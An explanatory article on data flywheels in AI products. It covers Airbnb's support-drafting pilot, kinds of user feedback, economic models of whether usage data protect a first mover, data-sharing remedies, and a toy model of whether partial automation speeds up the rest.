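# Deployment data flywheels and first-mover advantage in automation

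## What a data flywheel is and what it is claimed to do

A data flywheel is a loop in which people use a product, their use produces data that improve it, and the improvement brings more use. The name comes from the heavy wheel in an engine, which takes effort to start and then keeps turning on its own momentum. People use the term mostly for software that learns from examples, such as search engines, recommendation systems, driver assistance and chatbots. Usage data are whatever a firm records while customers use the product, including their questions, the system's answers, corrections, ratings and eventual outcomes.

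Many executives and investors conclude from this loop that the firm that deploys first will collect the most data, build the best product and stay ahead for good. That conclusion depends on several steps, any of which can fail.

### The loop, link by link

Customer support makes a good example because Airbnb has published a fairly detailed account of such a loop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a language model that drafts replies for the company's human support agents. (A chatbot that writes to customers directly would need the same links, minus the convenient human in the middle.)

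**Use.** A customer sends a message, the system retrieves relevant policies and past cases, and the model drafts two candidate replies. In the pilot, 40 agents serving US customers handled more than 5,000 cases this way. The loop works only if the cases the system handles now resemble those it will need to handle later, so a firm that sends its bot only easy questions won't collect data on harder ones.

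A data flywheel needs use to leave a record that separates good results from bad ones. In this example, each agent marked which draft was better and by how much, whether they adopted it and why, whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. They did this for about eleven cases a day and kept pace with colleagues who did no marking. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, the economist Hagiu (2024) counts Google's search and maps among the rare products where use naturally leaves such a record, and cars, furniture and credit scoring among those where usage is hard to track, reveals little, or is slow to reveal anything.

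**Selection and labelling.** Raw logs contain mistakes and contradictions, so Airbnb filtered them, partly with a second language model acting as a judge. The judge removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the retrieval models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. When the team trained on the same batches without the judge, the share of relevant documents among the top 75 retrieved fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citations got worse. Helpfulness and correctness barely changed, so discarding a third of the reply-writing examples did no measurable harm.

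For retraining to work, the surviving examples have to show the model something it does not yet do well, and they have to add to its old skills without displacing them. Airbnb got better document ranking by training on a mix of new and historical annotations than by training on the new ones alone, on recent cases as well as old ones.

Before releasing a new model, a company has to establish that it beats the old one. With the live loop, Airbnb's helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and the retraining cycle shrank from three months to weeks. But the older procedure, in which annotators worked offline through logs and simulated conversations, had already reached 0.691. About 60% of the helpfulness gain was therefore available without the live loop, whose clearest benefit was speed.

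A data flywheel differs from ordinary maintenance because improving the product leads to more use. In the Airbnb pilot, support agents adopted the improved model's drafts 4.5% more often, but these agents are employees whose company gave them the tool, and the pilot did not measure whether better support brought Airbnb more customers. For a flywheel to work this way, users must notice the improvement, have an alternative, and choose based on quality. A support bot might even be used less as it improves, because customers whose problems are solved do not write again.

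### What the different signals are worth

Most products lack trained staff who annotate every answer, and have to work with whatever users leave behind.

Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers, show whether someone liked a reply but give little information about what a better reply would have been. Some systems also ask for reasons, such as NVInfo AI, an internal assistant described in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), which stores structured feedback with data on each response. Training on ratings can also make a model worse in some respects. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on replies that agents had clearly preferred, helpfulness rose but citation accuracy fell. Training only on replies that agents had both preferred and adopted restored citation accuracy but somewhat reduced helpfulness.

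Edits and corrections are more informative, because the user supplies a better answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses three ways to use an edit: as a preference (the edited text beats the original), as supervision (the edited text is an example to imitate), and as a reward (roughly, the less the user rewrites, the higher the reward). The weakness is that people edit to suit their personal taste as well as to fix errors.

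When a support chatbot gives up or the customer demands a person, a human agent takes over, and the takeover marks exactly where the chatbot failed. The agent may then fail to solve the problem, or may solve it in a way the chatbot can learn little from, such as a refund that only a manager can authorise. The support system in *SkillEvo* (2026) therefore judges whether the agent solved the problem and whether the AI could reuse the solution before it extracts a lesson from the ticket.

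Final outcomes, such as whether the ticket stayed closed or the customer canceled, are closest to what the firm cares about. But they arrive late, and they reduce a long conversation to a single yes or no that many other things also influence.

Users also give feedback without being asked, when they rephrase a question or complain in the next message. Researchers disagree about its value. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted such reactions from two large collections of chat logs and found that using their content helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is how the benefit is measured. In their experiments, models that saw the feedback fixed the specific problem significantly more often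 than models that did not, yet the language models used as judges frequently preferred the unfixed answer. The two results are compatible, since feedback can be very useful for repairing one answer and still generalise poorly to other questions. If the finding about judges holds more widely, it is a problem for the release link, because a firm that relies on automated judges could reject real improvements.

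### Who benefits from whose data

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) presents a theoretical model of competition between two firms that learn from customers. It distinguishes two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers to improve the product for each of them. The paper's example is Google Maps, where every driver's phone contributes to the traffic predictions that other drivers see. In within-user learning, a firm uses a customer's own data to improve the product for that customer, as when a Nest thermostat adapts to one household's habits. A support bot can do both, by learning from everyone how people phrase a question about refunds and by remembering that one client always wants invoices in German.

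Across-user learning helps a firm win new customers because it improves the product for people who have never used it. Within-user learning only makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because they would have to train a rival's product from scratch.

The value of a data flywheel depends on the learning curve, the relation between the amount of data gathered and the quality of the product. Latecomers can catch up with modest amounts of data if the curve flattens early, but a curve that keeps rising favours the firm with the most data. That firm is usually the first mover, which here means the first to deploy an automated product at scale in a given field, whether or not it invented the product. Its advantage is defensible if a competent, well-funded rival could not close the gap within a few years.

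Data flywheels differ from network effects, though people often confuse the two. In a network effect, users benefit directly from the presence of other users, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one. In a data flywheel, users need never interact, and they gain from one another only if the firm turns their data into a better product. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that this usually makes the data version weaker. A rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, which is easier than acquiring customers. The firm often has little left to learn after relatively few customers. Users seldom choose a product because they expect other people's data to improve it later, and the firm has to keep paying for cleaning, processing and engineering. Data does have one advantage, which is that a firm can keep learning from the records of customers who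 have left, whereas a social network gains nothing from its former members.

The terminology is inconsistent. Many writers say "data network effects", and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies opinion in the Google search case, calls Google's loop simply "network effects". Hal Varian (2018), then Google's chief economist, had already objected to this usage in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*. He classes the phenomenon as learning by doing, the old observation that firms get better at making things as they make more of them, and points out that a company gains nothing from data it doesn't use. The distinction is sound, although Google had an obvious interest in the argument.

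### Three claims that travel together

Enthusiasts for data flywheels tend to make three claims together: usage data improve the product, automating part of a field speeds up automation of the rest, and rivals cannot catch the leader. These claims need separate evidence because each can be true even if the next is false.

Usage data can improve a product at the tasks it already does without helping to automate new ones. A support bot that has handled a million questions about late parcels may have become excellent at answering them. But if it passes every disputed refund to a human and nobody records what the human does, the parcel data don't help automate refunds. Self-acceleration is the stronger claim that automating part of a field causes the rest to be automated at an increasing rate, whether through data, reinvested profits or freed labour.

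Self-acceleration does not necessarily protect any firm from competition. For example, a coding assistant might help engineers automate the remaining parts of their own work. If its maker sells it to every software company, the whole industry speeds up and no single firm pulls ahead.

Usage data can also improve a product without protecting its maker from rivals, and speech recognition is the standard example. In *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, observes that a rival can raise accuracy from 90 to 91 percent much more easily than the leader can raise it from 94 to 95. He adds that since spoken words keep their meaning for a long time, the rival has years to collect its own recordings.

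A market leader can keep its lead with hardly any learning from data, so a lasting lead is not evidence of a data flywheel, even if the company owns a lot of data. Hagiu gives the example of Craigslist, the American classified-advertising site, which had revenues of about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees. It had no ratings or reviews and did not require an account. Buyers went there because the sellers were there, which is an ordinary network effect.

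### Where the idea came from

The idea developed around web search. In his essay *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly described Google as fundamentally a specialised database and tied the value of its software to the "scale and dynamism" of the data behind it. Google's staff expressed a similar view in an internal document quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia: "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back."

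The search loop that inspired the idea of a data flywheel was partly financial, though. The court's full description has five steps, and only the early ones concern learning. More data improve the results, better results attract users, users attract advertisers, advertisers bring revenue, and revenue pays for investment and for deals that bring in still more queries.

The best-known business version of the loop is the "Virtuous Circle of AI" in Ng's *AI Transformation Playbook* (2018), which again uses search as the example and describes the loop as hard for competitors to break into. Ng also warns executives against hoarding low-value data and mentions companies bought for data that turned out to be useless, though this advice seems to be repeated less often. In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, presented a more technical version. According to Dynamically Typed's summary of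 the talk, *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, Tesla's "data engine" used 221 hand-written triggers to pick out useful scenes from its cars, with as much emphasis on choosing data as on having it.

Casado and Lauten (2019) made an early case against the data flywheel in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that data often behave in the opposite way to normal economies of scale, because each new piece of unique data costs more to find and is worth less, as it overlaps with what the firm already has. Their main example is a support chatbot. Common questions ("Where is my package?") were quick to collect, but most questions were messy and many came up only once, and coverage levelled off at about 40% however much data the firm added.

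That 40% comes from one start-up's study of the chatbots of its day. Modern language models handle unfamiliar phrasings far better, so the number should carry little weight now. The argument about rising costs and falling value does not depend on that number, but it does depend on the nature of the rare cases. In his later letter, Ng draws a different lesson from the same kind of long tail. In web search, rare queries make up a large fraction of the total, so results keep improving for a long time as clicks accumulate, and the biggest engine can stay ahead. Which lesson applies depends mainly on whether rare cases add up to something most customers care about, and whether the firm gets the data free as a by-product of use or has to pay for each example. Casado and Lauten themselves accept that the answer varies by field.

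### What kinds of evidence exist

Nearly all the empirical work has trouble separating cause from correlation. Products improve and accumulate data over time, so quality and data rise together whether or not one causes the other. Varian notes that error rates in the ImageNet image-recognition contest fell for years because of better algorithms, hardware and expertise, while the number of training images stayed the same. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they isolate the effect of data, and in which claim they can address.

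| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models of competition | The conditions under which a data lead lasts | Whether a real market meets those conditions |
| Growth models | How fast automation spreads if finished tasks help with unfinished ones | Whether finished tasks do help, and how much |
| Data-scaling experiments | How far error falls when only the amount of data changes | Whether data from ordinary use are as informative as the experimental data |
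| Trials on live products | Whether a change to the product improves results for real users | Whether customers then leave a rival for it |
| Reports of failed loops | Which link broke, and how | How common such failures are, since firms rarely publish them |
| Studies of search engines | What extra clicks are worth at very large scale | Whether products with murkier feedback behave the same way |
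| Records of driving and robot fleets | Whether performance rises as experience accumulates | How much of the rise is due to experience, and how much to new sensors and algorithms |
| Market history | Whether early leaders kept their lead | Whether data were the reason |

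## Economic models of when usage data protect a leader

Hal Varian's complaint that data flywheels are only learning by doing is useful, because economists had already been modelling learning by doing for decades. Kenneth Arrow treated production experience as a source of productivity growth in 1962, and Michael Spence studied how such learning affects competition in 1981. In that literature a firm's costs fall as it produces more, while in most of the newer models of usage data its product gets better. In both cases, the question is whether the firm that starts first stays ahead.

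### Selling below cost in order to learn

Suppose two firms make identical products. Each firm's first unit costs 10 to make and every later unit costs 6. Two customers arrive, one after the other. Whichever firm wins the first customer will then face a rival whose costs are still 10, so it can charge the second customer just under 10 and earn about 4. Each firm is willing to lose up to 4 on the first sale to get that profit, and competition pushes the first price down to about 6. The winner gains a cost advantage that its rival can't overcome, but its total profit across the two sales is roughly zero.

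Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, analysed a fuller version in which two firms with differentiated products sell to a sequence of buyers whose tastes vary. "Increasing dominance" means that the firm with more experience is more likely to win the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" means that its chance of winning also grows with its lead. They found conditions that guarantee each property, but also built examples, with learning complete after only two sales, in which neither holds. Where the stronger property holds, the firms earn less than they would without learning, but learning benefits society as a whole.

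A firm can also use low early prices to drive out a rival, if the rival can save its fixed costs by leaving. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) finds that pricing below cost is neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of predation, and that a ban on predation could help or hurt consumers.

A lead gained through learning by doing often fades. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) explains that this happens because costs eventually reach a floor. Once the leader reaches it, further sales no longer lower its costs, while every sale the follower makes still lowers the follower's. If some customers like the follower's product enough to keep buying it, the follower reaches the floor too, and the firms then compete on equal terms. The leader keeps its advantage permanently only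 if the follower stops selling before reaching the floor.

### What a data lead is worth

Hagiu and Wright adapt this framework to usage data. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price over infinitely many periods. Each product has a standalone value, which doesn't depend on data, and a learning value, which rises with the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, up to a maximum. All customers buy from the firm with the better offer, so each period has a single winner. Firms and customers have full information, including both learning curves.

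The result is a formula for the incumbent's advantage, which in slightly condensed form is

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here f_I and f_E are the two firms' learning curves, N_I and N_E are the numbers of periods each has already won, and δ is the weight on next period's value relative to this period's. Δ is the discounted average learning value the incumbent would deliver if it won every period from now on, minus the same average for the entrant. The entrant wins now and in every later period if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least Δ; otherwise the incumbent does.

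An entrant whose product is worse today can still win customers by subsidising them. Each firm will pay up to the amount that winning a customer today adds to its future profits, and a firm with a lot left to learn may gain more from that customer than one that has already learned everything.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. The incumbent has finished learning and has a learning value of 10, while the entrant starts at zero and improves in equal steps.

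| Entrant's learning curve | Standalone edge the entrant needs, δ = 0.9 | Same, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10 after 4 periods | 2.26 | 1.19 |
| Reaches 10 after 20 periods | 6.05 | 3.91 |
| Reaches 12 after 4 periods | 0.71 | −0.57 |

In the first row, customers see a gap of 10 between the two products, but the entrant needs an edge of only 2.26 elsewhere to win because it could close the gap in four periods. If catching up takes twenty periods, the same data lead is worth almost three times as much. In the last row, the entrant has a better algorithm and a higher ceiling. If firms are patient, it wins the market even with no data and a slightly worse standalone product.

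These results depend heavily on subsidies. If both products have to be free, neither firm can pay customers to use a worse product for a while, so customers compare only the current products. The entrant would then need an edge of 10 in every row of the table. This caveat is important because many products that learn from usage, including web search, are free.

When firms can set prices, the firm that creates the most total value wins, so the outcome is efficient even though one firm serves everybody. Customers may still do badly, because the leader only has to match the losing firm's offer, and the losing firm offers smaller subsidies as it falls further behind. In the model, the leader therefore keeps all the gains from its own further learning. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to get some of these gains under less extreme forms of competition.

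### Learning curves, lock-in and expectations

The same formula determines who wins when learning is within-user, except that N is now the number of past purchases by a single customer. But the winner earns less than it would from across-user learning. Forward-looking customers realise that they will be harder to win back once a product has adapted to them, so they demand a lower price up front. If customers are short-sighted, the difference disappears.

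Better algorithms can strengthen a first mover in a young market and weaken it in a mature one. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, on which the first data are useless, later data help steadily, and the last data add nothing. If neither firm has reached the stretch where data help, a technique that reduces the data both need favors the firm with more data, which will get there first and now gets there sooner. If both firms are already on that stretch, the technique favors the laggard, because it shortens the distance to the top and gives the leader less time to benefit from its lead.

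Customers' beliefs about what others will choose matter when they have a reason to care about those choices, as with a cloud product that improves while people are using it. In the first row of the table (with δ = 0.9), the entrant needs an edge of 1.40 if customers together choose what is best for them as a group, but 2.26 if they all expect each other to stay with the incumbent. A product that people buy once and use for years creates a similar problem, since buyers want the one that later buyers will help to improve.

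Expectations can protect an incumbent even if the product is free and people can switch at any time, when across-user and within-user learning occur together. People don't want to personalise a product they expect everyone else to abandon. If two firms both start without data and expectations favour one of them, the other needs an advantage equal to the discounted value of whichever kind of learning is worth less. If either kind is worth nothing, it needs no advantage. Hagiu and Wright think Google's ordinary search results probably benefit from this effect.

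*Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, translates the theory for managers into conditions for a lasting advantage. Customer data must add a lot of value relative to everything else customers care about. Buyers of smart televisions, for example, want a good picture much more than they want viewing recommendations. The value must also keep growing with more data. Nest thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly, and Nest now has serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

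Usage data protect a leader only if the data stay relevant and rivals can neither find a substitute nor copy the resulting improvement. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that detects shoplifting, trained its software on 100,000 hours of surveillance footage, but other start-ups can get similar footage fairly easily. Rivals can easily imitate improvements to a visible feature, but they cannot see how a company has learned to route calls inside its call centre.

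Hagiu and Wright also warn against inferring the learning curve from accuracy alone. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99%. Most of the economic value lies in those last few points, because mistakes can kill people, so more data can still be valuable after the accuracy curve appears to flatten. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because nobody measured the learning curves.

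### Forcing a leader to share its data

If a data lead protects an incumbent, one remedy is to make the incumbent share its data, as a US court has ordered Google to do with some of its search data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, however, an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to spend money on winning customers now.

They analyze this for an incumbent that has finished learning and an entrant with the same learning curve. Data sharing helps customers if the entrant's standalone advantage is small, because such an entrant would not have offered much of a subsidy. It hurts them if the advantage is larger but still too small for the entrant to win before the data arrive. If the entrant would win immediately anyway, sharing does not affect customers.

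In the first row of the table, with δ = 0.9, suppose the incumbent must hand over all its data after one period. The model's formulas imply that customers gain 81 in total discounted value if the entrant's edge is 1, and lose 7 if it is 3. The gain becomes a loss at an edge of about 2.18. The loss is small because it lasts for only one period, in which the entrant waits for the data instead of trying to win customers. In this example, then, sharing can harm customers much less than it can benefit them. Customers lose over a wider range of edges when learning is within-user.

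Privacy rules can backfire for a related reason. Hagiu and Wright point out that a rule slowing everyone's learning does not harm an incumbent that has already learned what it needs, but holds back an entrant still trying to catch up.

### Why a market might tip to one firm

Prüfer and Schottmüller are much more pessimistic about competition. In their model, two firms compete on quality and cannot compete on price. They take turns to invest, and the cost of improving quality by an amount x is

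γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much user data help. A firm with the whole market pays only the first term. A firm with no customers pays both.

For almost any initial difference in quality, such a market eventually tips, meaning that one firm takes all the demand and its rival never recovers. With α = 0.4, γ = 1 and thirty periods, the formula implies that both firms can keep customers throughout only if the initial quality gap falls within a window less than 0.13 wide. Both firms have customers over a range of gaps 2 wide, so a lasting duopoly would be unlikely. Once α reaches 0.5, a firm that has lost all its customers gives up on improving, because the first small improvement costs at least as much as it brings in.

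After the market has tipped, the leader has little reason to innovate either. It can use its data mainly to deter rivals, because it could respond quickly and cheaply to any attempt at a comeback. An entrant with technology no better than the leader's would need more than half the market immediately after its first investment. Better technology reduces the share an entrant needs, but the advantage has to be substantial.

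These conclusions differ so much from Hagiu and Wright's for two reasons. First, a laggard in this model cannot cut its price to win users. That fits free services fairly well, although a search company can still buy users by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. Second, quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit and some customers always preferred the weaker firm, the follower would catch up, as it does in the older models. The leader's protection therefore depends largely on whether its data are still making the product noticeably better.

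Data sharing stops the tipping in their model because both firms then innovate at the same low cost. It does not always raise total welfare, since both firms spend money on similar improvements. Their numerical results suggest that the benefits outweigh this duplicated spending when data matter a lot for innovation.

They also describe a domino effect, in which a firm that dominates one market uses its data to improve its product in another and takes over that market too. This requires the data to be useful in the second market. Hagiu and Wright quote Dennis Mortensen, the founder of the meeting-scheduling company x.ai, who said that Google, despite having so many calendars and emails, had no data on negotiations between a software agent and a person. Mortensen had good reason to play down the threat from Google, but a firm can have a lot of data and still lack the data it needs for a new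 product.

### Industries that learn by deploying

Robots and self-driving cars must be deployed before they can generate data. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, study two identical firms that buy machines in two periods. Data from machines used in the first period make all machines more productive in the second. Each firm learns only from its own fleet when data are separate and from both fleets when data are pooled.

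If the price of output is fixed, pooling data benefits everyone. The two firms still deploy too few machines early on, because neither takes into account that its data will help the other.

Once the firms compete in the same market, pooling has a drawback. It makes both of them more productive, so they produce more and the price falls. Tong and Manea derive an exact threshold for the case in which each firm has a fixed fleet of size K and cannot expand later. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output and b measures how quickly extra output depresses the price. Productivity is ηF with separate data and ηP with pooled data. Both firms gain from pooling if and only if b is below

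b* = a / [2K(ηP + ηF)].

With a = 10, K = 1, ηF = 1 and ηP = 1.5, the threshold for b is 10 / (2 × 2.5) = 2. Pooling data makes the robots 50% more productive, which raises total output from 2 to 3. At b = 1, pooling lowers the price from 8 to 7 and raises the firms' combined revenue from 16 to 21. At b = 2.1, it lowers the price from 5.8 to 3.7 and combined revenue from 11.6 to 11.1, so the robots' owners are worse off.

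The same logic applies when demand is not a straight line. With fixed fleets, firms gain from pooling whenever the extra output raises the industry's total revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a small price cut increases sales by a larger percentage. Firms lose from pooling when demand is inelastic, as it often is for necessities. This exact threshold no longer applies once firms can choose how many machines to buy. In simulations that allow this choice, firms still gained from pooling in an elastic market and in a maturing one, but still did not gain in a market that could absorb little extra output.

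How many machines firms deploy early depends partly on how long the learning curve stays steep. Suppose two curves both have a slope of 0.5 at the point a firm would reach with only its own data. When pooling doubles the data, the first curve's slope is still about 0.5, and productivity rises by 0.5 over that stretch. The second curve's slope falls to 0.05, and productivity rises by only 0.2. If the price of output and the size of each fleet are both 1, and firms cannot expand later, Tong and Manea's test gives +0.5 for the first curve and −0.25 for the second. Pooling therefore encourages early deployment in the first case and discourages it in the second, where the firm has little left to learn once it has the rival's data.

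When firms pool their usage data, a firm that deploys more machines also strengthens its rival, and the effect lasts a long time if learning stays steep. Sharing therefore poses less competitive risk in an industry where learning is very fast and then stops than in one where it continues at a moderate pace for years.

The two firms in Tong and Manea's model are identical and start at the same moment, so neither is a first mover. The model helps explain whether firms would agree to pool their fleet data, but it cannot show whether an early fleet would keep its lead. Tong and Manea leave firms with different costs and fleet sizes to future work.

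### Know-how that stays with one model

Companies that build products on someone else's language model also have a flywheel. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that supplies a model, a deployer that adapts it into an application, and a rival developer that enters in the second period. As people use the application, the deployer learns how the first model behaves, where it fails and how best to adapt it. This knowledge lowers the cost of further work with the same model but does not help with the rival's model.

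A parameter k measures the strength of this effect. The flywheel makes the underlying model cheaper for an experienced deployer to adapt but does not improve the model itself, so it is closer to within-user learning than to the loop usually attributed to search engines. Hagiu makes a similar point about language models customised for one company, which improve as its staff use them and become harder for the company to replace.

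The developer also chooses how open to be, for instance by publishing model weights or tools. Openness encourages early use by making the model easier to adapt, but it also lets the deployer reuse some of what is public if it switches to the rival. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the first developer when k times its early use is at least equal to the first model's openness. The paper's formulas give three different strategies when used with the parameter values from one of its illustrations.

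| Strength of the flywheel, k | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Deployer stays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes |

If the flywheel is weak, the first mover does best to charge a high fee while it can and let the customer leave. If the flywheel is stronger, the first mover keeps the customer through secrecy. If it is stronger still, the first mover cuts its fee to build up the deployer's experience, much as the firms in the learning-by-doing models sell below cost.

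Forcing the developer to be fully open can then reduce early use, as forced data sharing can. At k = 0.25, the developer could no longer keep the deployer, so it would go back to the high fee. Early use would fall from about 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model would be easier to adapt. Use in the second period would rise, so total welfare would fall only if the early loss outweighed that gain. If know-how does carry over to the rival's model, this side effect can disappear, along with much of the first developer's protection.

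### When the contest starts again

All these models hold the technology fixed or nearly fixed. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it changes. Its "iterated incumbency contest" is a general model of rivalry that isn't specific to data. In each round there is some chance that the fundamentals shift and the incumbent has to defend its position. The contest favours the incumbent, which in one version needs to win only one battle, while the challenger has to win several in a row.

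Even so, the lead does not last if the game goes on long enough. Suppose that fundamentals shift in 20% of rounds and that the incumbent loses 10% of those rounds. It then has a 2% chance of losing its position in each round, and after 35 rounds it is slightly more likely than not to have lost it at least once. An incumbent that has won ten rounds is no better protected than one that has won a single round, so the challenger always has a reason to keep trying. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a tug-of-war, in which early wins accumulate until the laggard gives up.

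They offer Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as examples of leaders whose strengths depended on the technology of one era. The model applies to data flywheels only if a change of technology makes the old data much less valuable. Prüfer and Schottmüller think this is unlikely, arguing that a rival can poach a company's engineers but not its user data, and that new technology cannot easily destroy the advantage.

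Speech recognition shows that usage data can stop protecting a leader. Dictation software such as Nuance's Dragon used to need training on each user's voice, and it improved the more that person used it. Later systems were pre-trained on large existing databases and could recognize a new user's speech with little or no training. Hagiu and Wright note that many companies could suddenly offer speech recognition. Dragon's rivals no longer needed its recordings, which were still private.

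### Finding out which condition applies

In these models, a data lead can last if the learning curve stays steep, if rivals cannot pay for users, or if know-how does not transfer. Market shares rarely show which of these conditions an industry meets. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model would predict Google's long dominance in search, and so would Hagiu and Wright's if rare queries keep the learning curve rising. One would also expect that dominance if data hardly mattered and Google had bought the best default placements.

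Xu and colleagues make much the same point about their own model. A falling fee, greater openness and loyal customers would fit their "Dominate" strategy, but a better model or better marketing could also explain them. The researchers suggest measuring k directly by giving application teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work the teams need to reach the same quality on new tasks. If experienced teams save a lot of work on the familiar model and very little on a rival's, the know-how is real and does not transfer. If they save about as much on both, the know-how transfers, and experience with the first developer's model also benefits its competitor.

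## Models of whether partial automation speeds up the rest

Whether experience with one task carries over to others also affects how fast automation spreads through a field, whichever firm leads. Automation accelerates itself only if each improvement to a product brings in enough new data to make the next one come sooner. This is a demanding condition, and a product can improve with use without meeting it.

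### An illustrative model

A crude model shows how much. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real product. Suppose that a product's error rate e falls as its stock of data D grows, and that its usage U rises as the error rate falls:

e = D^(−β)

U = e^(−σ)

Here β measures how strongly extra data reduce errors, and σ measures how strongly users respond to the improvement. If all usage is informative, the firm gathers data in proportion to usage, and the stock grows at a rate

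dD/dt ∝ D^(βσ).

A mature product may learn very little from requests that it already handles well. If only failures are informative, the flow of useful data is usage multiplied by the error rate, which gives

dD/dt ∝ D^(β(σ − 1)).

The error rate falls at a proportional rate of β × (dD/dt) / D, so the exponent on D in the formula for dD/dt determines whether that rate rises or falls as data accumulate. If the exponent is exactly 1, the error rate falls by the same percentage every month. If it is above 1, the monthly percentage rises, which is the simplest form of self-acceleration. If it is below 1, the monthly percentage shrinks, even though the product keeps getting better and more popular.

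If β = 0.2, halving the error rate requires 2^5, or 32, times as much data. To halve it again in the same time, the firm must collect data 32 times as fast, so usage must multiply by 32 with each halving. If only failures are informative, halving the error rate also halves the chance that each use yields useful data, so usage must multiply by 64.

| Growth in usage each time error halves | Time for the next halving, if all usage is informative | Time for the next halving, if only failures are informative |
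|---|---|---|
| None | 32 times as long | 64 times as long |
| 2 times | 16 times as long | 32 times as long |
| 32 times | The same | Twice as long |
| 64 times | Half as long | The same |
| 128 times | A quarter as long | Half as long |

In this model, progress becomes very slow even if a product's usage doubles each time its error rate halves, which is growth most firms would welcome. Progress is slower still if usage stays constant. In that case, if all usage is informative and one halving takes a month, the next takes almost three years and the one after that takes 85 years.

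These results are sensitive to β, which researchers have to measure for each kind of task. At β = 0.5, halving the error rate takes only four times the data, so usage has to quadruple (or multiply by eight if only failures are informative). Usage may also respond less smoothly than the formula assumes. It could easily jump by more than a factor of 32 when a product becomes reliable enough for people to leave it unsupervised, and the loop would then accelerate for a while.

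### What happens when the users run out

Suppose usage does multiply by 32 at each halving, all of it is informative, and each halving takes a year. A product that starts with a millionth of its potential usage will saturate its market after about four years, because 32^4 is roughly a million, and its error rate will have fallen to a sixteenth of its initial value. Usage is then constant, so the next halving takes about nine years and the one after that takes 286. A product that starts with 1% of its potential usage gets only one and a third halvings before it runs out of new users.

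A stronger response from users exhausts the market sooner. With an exponent above 1, the error rate in the equation reaches zero on a definite date, but a real product would run out of new users first. The loop can continue only if the market grows, for instance because a support bot that could only answer questions learns to issue refunds. The analysis then has to cover the other tasks in the field and whether data from the old tasks help with the new ones.

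*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of the same test. It models AI progress as a network of inputs and outputs. Each link has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of loops that feed the same variable add up. If the total is below 1, growth fades; if it is exactly 1, growth is exponential; and if it is above 1, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour. In the illustrative model, the loop's strength is βσ if all usage is informative.

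Cunningham and colleagues are mainly interested in the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They roughly estimate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and say it is rising. Customers are not part of this loop, so a stronger loop would not show that the data flywheel works. They treat data as a possible bottleneck, and as something a richer economy can afford to collect more of. They also point out that elasticities can change, so even a loop that meets the 15% threshold today may accelerate only briefly.

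### Why deployment might speed up the rest

A deployed system encounters work that no existing dataset covers. Much of what a claims adjuster or a purchasing manager knows has never been written down, and a developer may not discover that a task exists until its system gets stuck on it.

Automating one step can also make the next step easier to automate. Once software has turned a company's invoices into structured data, matching them to orders is much easier. Once software does the matching too, the mismatches that people still resolve by hand become training examples for the next system.

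Copies of an AI system could also pool what they learn, which human workers can do only slowly and partially. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, imagines copies of one model working in many different jobs and combining their lessons, so that a single system in effect learns every job at once. He calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it might need no further progress in algorithms, though it would need continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as a person does. Patel argued in June 2025 that language models lacked this ability, and gave even odds that they would match people at learning white-collar work by 2032.

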